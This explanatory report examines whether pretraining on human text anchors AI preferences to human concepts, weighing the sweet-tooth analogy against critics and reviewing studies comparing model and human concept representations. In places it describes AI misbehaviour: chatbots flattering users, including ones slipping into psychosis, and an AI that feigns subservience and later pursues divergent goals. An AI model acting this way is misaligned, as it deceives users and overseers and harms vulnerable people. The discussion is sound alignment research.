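# Whether pretraining on human text anchors AI preferences to human concepts

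## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains them to act. They pick up a working grasp of honesty, kindness and harm from it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, disagree about how this affects the models' preferences. Some expect a model's eventual preferences to grow out of these human concepts and stay close to them, an effect called anchoring in this report. Others expect preferences that seem familiar at first but later become unfamiliar, and their best-known illustration is the human sweet tooth.

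### The sweet tooth

For our ancestors, sweet food was usually nourishing. Those who enjoyed sugar ate more of it, survived more often and left more children, so the liking spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give this account in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of its online supplement. They describe sweetness as a proxy, meaning something that accompanied the target of selection and that people came to like instead, because genes could link pleasure to a taste far more easily than to an idea of nutrition. The difference between liking sweetness and liking nutrition had no consequences while sweet foods were mostly fruit and honey.

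Inventions now let people satisfy the same liking for sweetness without the benefit that once caused it to spread. People eat ice cream for the taste, often well past the point where it does them any good. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides no calories, because the body does not break it down for energy (International Food Information Council Foundation, 2018). American regulators approved it in 1998, according to CSPI's *Chemical Cuisine Rating*, a consumer group's guide to additives, and manufacturers now put it in soft drinks and ice cream.

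Yudkowsky and Soares also use ice cream as an exercise in prediction. Aliens who studied human evolution and worked out that people crave fat, sugar and salt might predict a taste for bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and be surprised by ice cream. The blog post *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving rendered bear fat with honey and flaky salt to about ten people at a writing retreat. Of the six who filled in a survey, three scored ice cream higher, two scored the bear fat higher, and one gave both full marks. The blogger admits that people who volunteer to eat bear fat are a biased sample. Still, the tasting helps separate two things the aliens might try to predict. It seems fairly easy to guess what people would enjoy if somebody handed it to them, but harder to guess what they will mass-produce, because that depends on facts such as cows being easier to farm than bears.

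Yudkowsky and Soares use this story to forecast how AI will behave. They expect training that rewards helpful behaviour to leave a model with drives toward things that merely accompanied helpfulness, and they expect a more capable model to find its own equivalents of diet soda. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they write that an AI may act subservient while it is "young and dumb" and later end up "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience". They offer flattery as a possible present-day example of such a drive. People who rate a chatbot's answers tend to reward the pleasing ones, and the ratings do not distinguish helping a user from getting the user to say that the answer helped. Some chatbots have kept flattering users who were sliding into psychosis.

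In the podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares argues that a model's good behaviour during training is weak evidence about what it would do with more options, just as early humans' behaviour was weak evidence about what they cared about. The theory that they cared about having descendants and the theory that they cared only about things like sex and tasty food predict much the same behaviour in the ancestral environment. An observer watching people thrive there could not have told which theory was true, and at most might have noticed them eating too much honeycomb.

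*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* criticises this story on the grounds that natural selection favoured reproduction, not calories as such. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar damages health and fertility, so sucralose arguably brings people nearer to the ancestral target. That seems right about sucralose, but the failure is then the earlier one of overeating sugar. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, makes the more damaging objection that such tastes were foreseeable. Any creature with limited brainpower has to rely on rough detectors for useful things like calories, and sooner or later something new will set off the detector without supplying the calories. If so, AI developers could predict many failures of this kind and prevent them. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that this account explains the taste for ice cream but hardly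 explains poetry, chess or monasticism. These objections weaken the claim that the results of training must be unpredictable, but they don't refute the point that matters most for anchoring, which is that a liking formed around a proxy can look exactly right until the options change.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and developers set those numbers in stages.

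Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives stretches of mostly human-written text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the penalty, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a base model, which is very good at continuing text but has not been trained for a particular role. Given the opening of a sermon or a ransom note, it continues the text in the same style.

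Many developers then add a stage called midtraining. The model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller, selected set, such as textbooks, computer code or documents that describe how an AI assistant should behave.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks. Greenberg describes the usual steps in the same interview. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Developers then use its scores to train the original model through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Soares describes a newer variety, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning about a mathematics problem and training strengthens the chains that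 reach the correct solution.

In pretraining, human text supplies a correct answer at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model gets a score that does not show what was good about the behaviour that earned it. The model can therefore learn a proxy for the intended goal. *IABIED Book Review*, a long summary of the debate over the book, describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked up the coin. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned identical scores throughout training, so nothing in training favoured the goal the researchers intended.

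That AI, however, had not been trained on any text, and it started its task without a concept of a coin. A language model already has many concepts when post-training begins. The dispute is mainly about whether this difference changes the outcome.

### Concepts and preferences, in testable terms

We can ask about anchoring with just two working definitions, without settling whether a language model has feelings or an inner life.

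A concept is an internal category that a model or a person uses to sort cases and draw inferences. To test whether a model has the human concept of lying, a researcher can give it new cases (a white lie, an honest mistake, a true statement chosen to mislead) and compare its sorting with that of a group of people. The researcher can also check whether the model infers that someone who lied knew the truth and has probably lost some trust. With access to the network, the researcher can look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when lying is at issue, alter it, and see whether the sorting changes. A model that does well on all these tests has something close to the human concept, whatever else may be going on inside it.

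A preference, or "want", is a steady tendency to choose one kind of option over another. Testing for one means repeating the choice under varied conditions. If a model reports its own mistakes when it has nothing to lose, that is little evidence that it prefers honesty. If it still reports them when the wording changes, when the order of the options changes, and when a false report would earn a higher score, then it does prefer honesty. A model that is honest only under some phrasings has a habit that depends on the phrasing rather than a preference for honesty.

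Researchers have to test a model's concepts and its preferences separately, since a model can pass one test and fail the other. In the Greenberg interview, Soares gives the example of a chatbot that, when asked, correctly answers that a person with signs of psychosis should get some sleep, which is evidence about its concepts. The same chatbot then tells such a person something quite different in a real conversation, which is evidence about its preferences.

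### Three strengths of anchoring

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a motivation human-like if it is structured by human-like concepts, whether or not people actually have that motivation. By this definition, an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, the stock example of a disastrous goal, would have a human-like motivation if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean.

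The definition separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest, anchoring in concepts, is that a model's preferences use human concepts. The paperclip maximizer satisfies it completely, so this claim offers little comfort on its own. A more demanding claim, anchoring on familiar options, is that the model chooses as people would within the range of situations and options its training covered (the training distribution). The most demanding, anchoring on new options, is that the model also chooses as people would when faced with kinds of choice that neither the training text nor the training tasks contained. Sucralose was a new option for humans, whose tastes had formed around fruit. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky and Soares as especially interested in this case, with new technology supplying the options that expose a hidden difference between the model's preferences and people's.

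"As people would" has to allow for some variation, because people disagree. Carlsmith imagines Bob and Sally, who are both strongly committed to honesty and agree in practically every ordinary case, but apply the idea differently in far-fetched hypothetical ones. It would be unreasonable to expect a model to match people more closely than Bob and Sally match each other, so a sensible standard is that its choices fall within the range of human ones.

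These claims do not each depend on the one before. Carlsmith imagines a concept, "schmonesty", that produces honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. An AI that cared about schmonesty would be anchored on familiar options without having quite the human concept, and it might even do acceptably on new ones. Carlsmith notes that image classifiers are fooled by doctored pictures that would fool no person, so they evidently do not recognise cats the way people do. Yet he thinks they can be reliable enough on pictures unlike those they trained on. A concept that differs from the human one therefore makes an AI's behaviour in new cases less certain, but does not guarantee that it will fail.

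Some of the public disagreement arises because people don't state how strong a claim about anchoring they mean. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they take as signs of alien drives, including the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT turning sycophantic after an update. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that all the behaviour on the list is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. Their reply is a good point about concepts. But a chatbot that rants like Hitler is already choosing badly among familiar options by almost anyone's standard, and its use of human ideas gives little reason to trust it with unfamiliar options.

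### The argument in four premises

The optimist case can now take a definite form. It has four premises:

1. Pretraining gives models human concepts.
2. The concepts are there before the model's goals form.
3. Post-training builds the goals from those concepts.
4. Goals built in this way still lead the model to choose as people would when the options are new.

If all four hold, a language model's preferences differ from the human sweet tooth in the way that matters here, and they should stay anchored to human concepts even when the model encounters new options comparable to ice cream and sucralose.

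Carlsmith defends much of the first half. He argues that current models have to grasp what "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" mean at a very early stage, whereas natural selection shaped human desires long before anyone had a concept of genetic fitness. He is more careful about premise 3. He grants that a model could know what honesty means and be indifferent to it, and claims only that having the concept early makes it more likely to end up structuring what the model wants. He also finds it quite plausible that the motivations of today's models would turn out to be strange if researchers really understood them. He bases his hopes for safety on the idea that an AI with somewhat strange motives could still reliably refuse to seize power.

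The optimist's argument depends most on premise 4. Together, the other three premises establish only that an AI's preferences are anchored in human concepts, and a paperclip maximizer could satisfy all three. Good behaviour on familiar options doesn't settle the matter either, since both sides expect it. An optimist therefore needs some reason to think that goals made of human concepts will extend to new cases roughly as human goals do.

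In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking. But they answer that drives connected to those concepts need not aim at what people mean by them. An agent can share our concepts and still want something else, and the difference may show only when it has options that nobody had during its training.

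## Why evolution could not make us want nutrition itself, and why AI training might do better

According to Premise 2 of the optimist's argument, a language model has human concepts before its goals form. Our ancestors, by contrast, liked sweetness long before anyone had an idea of nutrition. Optimists think this explains much of why people evolved to like a proxy for nutrition. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what kept evolution from giving people a desire for nutrition itself, and whether AI training faces the same obstacle.

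### What genes can connect to a reward

Genes build the same type of taste receptor cell in the same place in nearly everyone, along with the nerves that lead from it towards the brain's reward system, which reinforces whatever behaviour has just occurred. Selection could therefore strengthen the link between sweetness and pleasure in animals that did not know what sweet food was good for.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same mechanism with a squirrel that hoards nuts. It hoards out of compulsion, probably without knowing that buried nuts will be food later. To hide nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring, it would need a brain that understood winter, eating and mating and how they are linked, but its ancestors had to survive winters before any such brain existed. The compulsion works less well than a plan would.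 Yudkowsky and Soares mention a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hid, mostly, it seems, because they forgot where the nuts were. They add that beavers plug holes where they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that genes could have made people want nutrition only by supplying a concept of health, knowledge of how a food's healthiness relates to its look and taste, and a link from that knowledge to the desire to eat. The pessimists therefore accept, and even depend on, the optimists' account of how evolution worked. The two sides disagree about whether AI training has the same limits.

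Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, offers a reason why evolution could not have added the missing link later, once people had the concept. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees, and expect it to learn a concept of a tree much like ours. Before training, they can't write a program that reads the number of trees off the network's internal activity, because they don't know where in the network the concept will form or what pattern will encode it. Turner argues that, for the same reason, genes can't specify a brain circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about death, family or being cheated. Learned concepts probably reside in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which probably starts out with more or less random connections. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Genes can specify circuits that respond to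 the senses, because the nerve cells that carry those signals are in predictable places. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces, connected to the cells that carry signals out of the retina.

Turner argues against the possibility that each concept forms in the same relative position in every brain, where an inborn circuit could check for it. He points out that the brains of people blind from birth have a very different layout. A circuit that checked where sighted people have the concept of a person would check the wrong place, yet blind people still come to care about others. Turner first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at under 4 percent, raised it to about 8 percent after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, and then lowered it to 3 percent.

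The genome is also small. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* (2022), a behaviour-genetics critique of Turner's approach, compares roughly 25,000 genes with some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or about four billion synapses per gene. The commenter guesses that a few thousand lines of code could describe our inborn reward circuits, whereas describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Genes do influence what people value, which is partly why relatives tend to have similar values, but a gene can change how strongly a circuit responds, or how readily the brain learns, without referring to any concept.

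Some readers thought Turner underrated what a rough signal can achieve, and one commenter on the essay gave imprinting as an example. A chick has an inborn circuit that responds to large moving things that stay nearby, which are almost always its parents. While this circuit directs the chick's behaviour, the rest of its brain learns what its parents look like, and from then on the chick follows only them or a very good imitation. The crude signal therefore has to be right only for a while. If it is wrong during that period, the chick can attach itself to a human or a glider instead. Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, so genes never had to locate a hidden concept.

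Another commenter argued that elaborate controls for fear, hunger and the like evolved long before the cortex. In the commenter's account, the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so merely thinking of an armed stranger sets off the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, and asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes access to abstract ideas.

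These objections narrow Turner's conclusion but don't overturn it. A crude signal can produce a desire for a learned thing if the senses can detect a reliable sign of that thing during learning. A chick's parents have such a sign, while nutrition has a few weak ones, such as taste and fullness, and genetic fitness has none that an animal could notice.

### How training could attach a goal to a concept

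Carlsmith stresses that concepts arrive early in AI training, which is one reason to expect it to do better than evolution. Quintin Pope gives another in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working.) The animals of one generation carry out billions of learning steps between them, but everything they learned is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Developers, by contrast, post-train the same network they pretrained, with all its concepts still in place.

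Turner's tree problem might seem to catch the developers too, since they don't know where in the network the concept of honesty is. But gradient descent can strengthen a connection without anyone knowing its location. A deliberately simple model shows how. Suppose that, as the network composes an answer, one internal signal, *h*, is high if the answer is honest, and another, *c*, is high if the answer sounds confident. The probability *p* of giving that answer is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) of the sum *w*ₕ*h* + *w*꜀*c*, where the two weights are adjustable parameters. If the answer earns a score *R*, a standard rule of reinforcement learning changes the weights by

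Δ*w*ₕ = η*R*(1 − *p*)*h*  and  Δ*w*꜀ = η*R*(1 − *p*)*c*,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. With a positive score, the rule strengthens the influence of whichever signals were active, wherever they are in the network. If the network has no signal for honesty, *h* is zero and the reward has nothing to strengthen until training has built one. Evolution was in roughly that position with nutrition. If pretraining has already supplied the signal, the reward can begin to strengthen it at once.

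The pessimists' worry also follows from these equations, because the reward strengthens the confident tone. If *c* is typically twice as large as *h* in the answers that score well, the weight on *c* grows twice as fast as the weight on *h*. Training can separate honesty from a confident tone only through answers that have one without the other, and only if the scores for those answers favour honesty.

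### Does it matter which came first?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent tends to "grab whatever mechanisms are easiest to cause immediately-more-useful behavior". Such a mechanism may be a shallow impulse, more like an urge to hoard nuts than a plan for winter, and they suspect that flattery is one. They think it fairly likely that even an AI that becomes superintelligent would first go through a stage with many such impulses and inherit a muddle of goals from them.

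The optimist can answer that the easiest mechanism depends on what the learner already has. For the squirrel's ancestors, a compulsion was far easier to evolve than a brain that understood winter. A pretrained network already has a concept of honesty, so using it may be no harder than using a shortcut. Pope cites an experiment with RoBERTa, an early language model, as evidence that pretraining can change what a model learns from the same limited examples. Pretraining moved RoBERTa away from shortcuts and memorisation and towards rules based on the structure of language. That is encouraging, but the experiment concerned grammar, and its examples were compatible with more than one rule. In post-training, the scores are sometimes wrong in a consistent direction. If raters regularly prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant truth, a model that has the concept of honesty still scores higher by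 ignoring it.

Humans look like a counterexample to the idea that learning a concept anchors preferences to it, because most adults have a fair grasp of nutrition and crave sugar anyway. The optimist will say that people learned the concept too late, when sugar was already linked to pleasure, and that this link persists whatever they believe about sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede in a footnote that what people know about nutrition sometimes changes what they eat, even against their cravings.

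That reply is fair, but it depends on a further assumption. In humans, a drive can survive the arrival of a better concept if the drive came first. The optimist therefore has to hold that a model forms no important drives of its own before it has the concepts, which is not obvious. A model might pick up a goal while learning to predict text, before it has any concept of what its developers will later want from it. The usual answer is that pretraining scores each prediction on the next token alone. It doesn't reward the model for steering events further ahead, so any goal the model acquired should be extremely short-sighted and would make little sense once reinforcement learning began. This seems plausible for the model's own goals, but the text is also full of characters who pursue goals, and the model learns to write them.

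A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that the order matters at all, given how much text a modern model receives. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would take a person tens of thousands of years to read. The commenter guesses that so much training gives a model ample time to learn a quick way of representing the world, then switch to one that is slower to learn but predicts the text slightly better. If so, the fact that a model learned a concept early is weak evidence that it will keep it.

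The objection does little to weaken the optimist's case if it applies only to pretraining. It implies that the network ends up with whatever concepts best predict human writing, and if those are human concepts, it doesn't matter when the network learned them. The objection is more serious if it also applies to post-training. A model might begin by pursuing honesty as people understand it and then, after enough reinforcement learning, pursue something else that scores slightly higher.

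It is unclear how much training would be enough. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) infers from how large pretraining is that tendencies acquired early "may be difficult to overwrite". If early concepts last because of pretraining's size, their advantage should shrink as developers devote a larger share of training to reinforcement learning, which they have been doing. Premise 2 could then be true of a model but give less and less support to premise 3.

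### Whether ice cream is a failure of training

Pope also objects to what Yudkowsky and Soares count as training in the ice cream story. They treat life in the ancestral environment as the training and modern life as the test, but Pope counts each person's own lifetime as the training. A person eats ice cream, the taste activates the inborn reward circuits, and the person becomes more likely to eat ice cream again. This is how learning normally works, and anyone with a record of which actions had earned a reward could have predicted the result.

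On this account, the people who learned to hunt gazelle and the people who now like ice cream are separate trained systems, and neither left its training environment. Evolution gave them similar brains with similar reward circuits, but each brain was trained in its own surroundings. For an AI to go wrong in the same way, it would have to do the bad thing during training and earn a reward for it, and developers could prevent that by not rewarding it. Pope worries more about scenarios in which an AI behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.

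One critic replied that this advice amounts to telling developers to use the true reward function, which nobody can write down. Pope said he was only denying that ice cream illustrates a failure that alignment researchers need to study, not proposing anything. He granted that avoiding bad rewards is not easy, since many developers train with a learned reward function whose exact shape they don't know. The critic also thought that evolution and lifetime learning both count as training. He compared a language model's long training to a person's evolutionary history, and the short period in which it interprets each conversation to a person's life.

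Another participant argued that developers choose the reward mechanism, not the individual rewards, and that once an agent moves beyond its curated training data and learns from new experience, developers are in the same position as evolution was. One reply was that an AI need not learn while deployed. Developers could log the events the system failed to predict, use the log to improve a simulator, and retrain the system there in batches with rewards they choose.

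This exchange reflects an older disagreement about how much lifetime learning shapes the human mind. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes writes that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including its reward function, and that each brain then runs this algorithm over a lifetime. He contrasts this view with a school that gives lifetime learning a smaller role, which he associates with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

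Pope seems right about the mechanism, but his reassurance holds only where developers can see what they are rewarding. A reward model scores far more answers than anyone could read, and it can give high scores to things its designers never considered, much as the inborn response to sugar rewards eating ice cream. An AI could discover such things during training, and the developers might see only that its scores were rising.

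The comparison with evolution also leaves out learning within a lifetime, which gives some reason for optimism. Nearly everyone comes to care about other people, even though Turner argues that genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about them. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Pope argues that most high-level human values are learned, and emerge as simple inborn rewards interact with a person's surroundings. If so, crude rewards acting on a learner with rich concepts have produced friendship and loyalty as well as a taste for dessert. Neither side has explained well why they led to values like loyalty in some cases and tastes like the one for dessert in others.

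### Selective breeding as a rival analogy

Several critics of Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce and the environment they are tested in, much as developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring. The favourite example is dogs, which over some ten thousand years alongside people have developed a strong oxytocin response to human faces, smaller adrenal glands than wolves, and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

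This analogy changes the standard of success. Breeders selected dogs for behaving well in the home, and owners judge them by that rather than by how many puppies they have. Similarly, people's use of contraception is little evidence of what would have happened if somebody had been breeding them for friendliness. One critic guesses that people bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have kept both traits across the whole range of situations in which people now live.

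Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers are in the position of natural selection rather than an engineer, because they don't know what structures inside the network produce the behaviour they want. But breeders didn't know what was happening inside their animals either, and they got friendly dogs. A better objection to the comparison with dogs is that no dog has ever faced the change in options that a very capable AI would face. If an assistant became able to act without human oversight, it would have choices that developers could hardly reproduce convincingly beforehand. Even the writer who relies most on the dog comparison is unsure on this point. He suggests that superintelligent dogs might no longer need us, because they could build a world of ideal owners who play with them and care for them better than we do.

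Breeding also doesn't remove the obstacle that Turner describes, because breeders work through genes, and no gene in a dog refers to what people want from a companion. A child has concepts that goals can attach to, but parents can't change the child's inborn rewards, some of which favour bullying or theft. AI developers can choose the rewards and apply them to a learner that already has concepts. In this respect they are better placed than evolution, breeders or parents, as long as the concepts a network learns from text really are close to ours.

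## Do language models learn human concepts?

Premise 1 is that pretraining gives models human concepts. Researchers can test this by comparing how a model and a person relate birds to other things. If both rate a robin as more like a sparrow than like a penguin, and they agree on thousands of such judgements, they have probably organised their concepts in similar ways. Researchers can't compare the concepts directly, because a model's concept of a bird is a pattern of numbers in a network, a person's is a pattern of activity in nerve cells, and the two have no units in common.

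### Comparing a model's concepts with a person's

In a widely used test, a participant looks at three objects and picks the odd one out. Nobody tells participants what to base the choice on, so they use whatever seems relevant. Researchers turn the choices into a measure of similarity. *From photos to sketches*, which compares how people and neural networks process pictures of objects, defines the similarity of two objects as the share of trials containing both in which participants picked the third as the odd one out.

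A small example shows the arithmetic. All its numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people judge every possible triplet of a strawberry, a banana, a fire engine and a bicycle, and a language model answers each question 100 times. When the strawberry and the fire engine appear with the banana, 40 people reject the banana, presumably because the other two are red. When they appear with the bicycle, 20 people reject the bicycle. The similarity of strawberry and fire engine is therefore (40 + 20)/200, or 0.30. The model rejects the third object only 5 times out of 100 in each case, which gives 0.05. The same sum for all six pairs produces a table for each side:

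| Pair (invented figures) | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry, banana | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| strawberry, fire engine | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| strawberry, bicycle | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| banana, fire engine | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| banana, bicycle | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| fire engine, bicycle | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²),

where *x* is the people's figure for a pair, *y* is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are the column averages (one third in both cases). This comes to 0.666/√(0.498 × 0.963), or about 0.96. A correlation of 1 would mean that the columns rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 that they have no such relationship. By this measure the agreement is excellent, even though colour makes no difference to the model's answers. The two obvious pairs, fruit with fruit and vehicle with vehicle, supply two thirds of the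 top half of the fraction.

The THINGS database, a standard set of 1,854 everyday objects, has 1.06 billion possible triplets, too many for people to judge them all. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, 1.46 million judgements are enough to predict people's other choices nearly as well as their own inconsistency allows. The prediction method scores each object on a few dozen dimensions, such as how colourful or animal-like it is. To calculate how similar two objects are, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. It adjusts the scores until the most similar pair in a triplet is usually the pair that people kept together.

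Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity instead of asking it questions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* uses this approach to simulate 20 million choices. For each set of three objects, a program finds the two that produce the most similar internal activity and treats the third as the odd one out.

### Agreement on everyday objects

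Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on a large scale in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They used about 4.7 million choices that 12,340 online participants had made among the THINGS objects. They gave the same triplets to GPT-3.5 as written descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model (one that also processes images), as photographs. They derived 66 dimensions from each set of choices.

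Many of the models' dimensions matched human ones. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 31 of GPT-3.5's. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. Du and colleagues also used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories. Sorting by the human dimensions was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for GPT-3.5's and 78 percent for Gemini's. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

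For 48 of the objects they gathered every triplet and correlated the tables directly, as in the strawberry example. The correlation with the human table was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, a small multimodal model, and 0.51 for a small version of Llama 3.1, a text-only model. This agreement is substantial but leaves plenty of room for difference. People also disagree with one another, and Du and colleagues estimate that no method could predict more than about 67 percent of individual human choices in this task, where guessing gives 33 percent.

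Colour accounts for some of the difference. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model did, even though Gemini had seen the photographs. The models instead divided some categories more finely, for example into wild animals and livestock. Du and colleagues think a prompt that draws attention to redness could bring a model's choices closer to people's. If so, the model has the concept of red but gives it less weight than people do. Premise 1 doesn't cover such differences in weighting, which can lead two agents with the same concepts to decide a case differently.

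Other studies also find weaker agreement where the senses matter most. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people judged the similarity of materials and made the same choice in 47 percent of triplets, against 33 percent expected by chance. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compares human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings were close to people's in domains such as emotion, but less close on words' connections with the senses and bodily movement.

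That pattern is mildly encouraging for the optimist, since people learn what counts as betrayal largely through stories, arguments and gossip, all of which are common in text. But rating the emotional tone of the word "betrayal" is much easier than deciding whether a particular act was a betrayal. These large comparisons also used objects or single words, so they support premise 1 only indirectly where it matters most. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* used the odd-one-out test with people on emotion words. A moral version could present people and models with three acts, such as flattering a friend, keeping a surprise party secret and hiding a car's faults from a buyer, and compare which one they pick as the odd one out.

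### The gap within categories

A language model can agree with people about which things are birds but disagree about which birds are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic data sets, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and used them to test more than 40 models.

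Researchers first tested whether language models group words into the same categories as people. They took each word's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it, and used a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide the words into as many clusters as people had categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. To test typicality, the researchers measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. Most models scored below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same order.

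This gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did about as well as modern language models on the categories and better than most of them on typicality. Word2Vec is unlikely to represent the concept of a bird better than a model with 70 billion parameters, so the typicality test seems to depend heavily on how a model stores single words, which may have little to do with how it uses a concept in a sentence. Du and colleagues tested models both by asking them questions and by measuring their embeddings. The correlation with people was lower with embeddings, falling from 0.70 to 0.42 for Qwen2-VL but only from 0.51 to 0.49 for Llama 3.1, so the choice of method may explain only part of the gap. Shani and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because they needed access to embeddings.

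They also report that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories. Their measure is

𝓛 = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β*D*,

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is, *D* is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster, and β sets the balance between them. Lower is better, and the models' clusters scored lower than human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly. That may be true, but k-means chooses clusters precisely to make *D* small, so it would be odd if its clusters did badly.

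One of their findings supports premise 2. They examined 57 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open language model, taken during pretraining. The model's overlap with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved only gradually over the remaining 450,000 or so. Broad human categories therefore appear early in pretraining, long before any post-training could attach a goal to them.

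### Why different learners might reach the same concepts

There are two well-known arguments that this agreement is not a coincidence. The first comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet almost all of its effects on distant objects depend on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that most systems are like this, and that the few quantities that summarize them are the high-level concepts people use. If so, a wide variety of minds should learn roughly the same concepts.

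*Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of his research, separates this hypothesis from the redundant information hypothesis, a mathematical account of what an abstraction is. Under the latter, an abstraction is information that many separate parts of a system carry. Temperature is an example, since anyone can estimate it from any reasonably large sample of the air.

Natural abstraction is most plausible for physical things that people care about, like trees and children, and it's less clear that it extends to honesty. Whether a true but misleading statement is honest depends on human purposes and conventions, and a learner that knew only physics might never need to make that distinction. But a language model needs something like the human concept of dishonesty to predict how people will describe a salesman who hides a car's faults, whether or not other kinds of minds would form that concept.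 The model will probably also learn what people merely mistake for honesty, and the hypothesis doesn't predict whether a goal will be based on honesty or on what people mistake for it.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. The paper proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. Much of the evidence comes from counting shared neighbours. A vision model processes a set of pictures, and a language model processes their captions. For each item, such as a captioned picture of a heron, the researchers list the ten other items that each model places nearest to it. If four items appear on both lists, the overlap for the heron is 0.4. The models' score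 is the average overlap across all the items.

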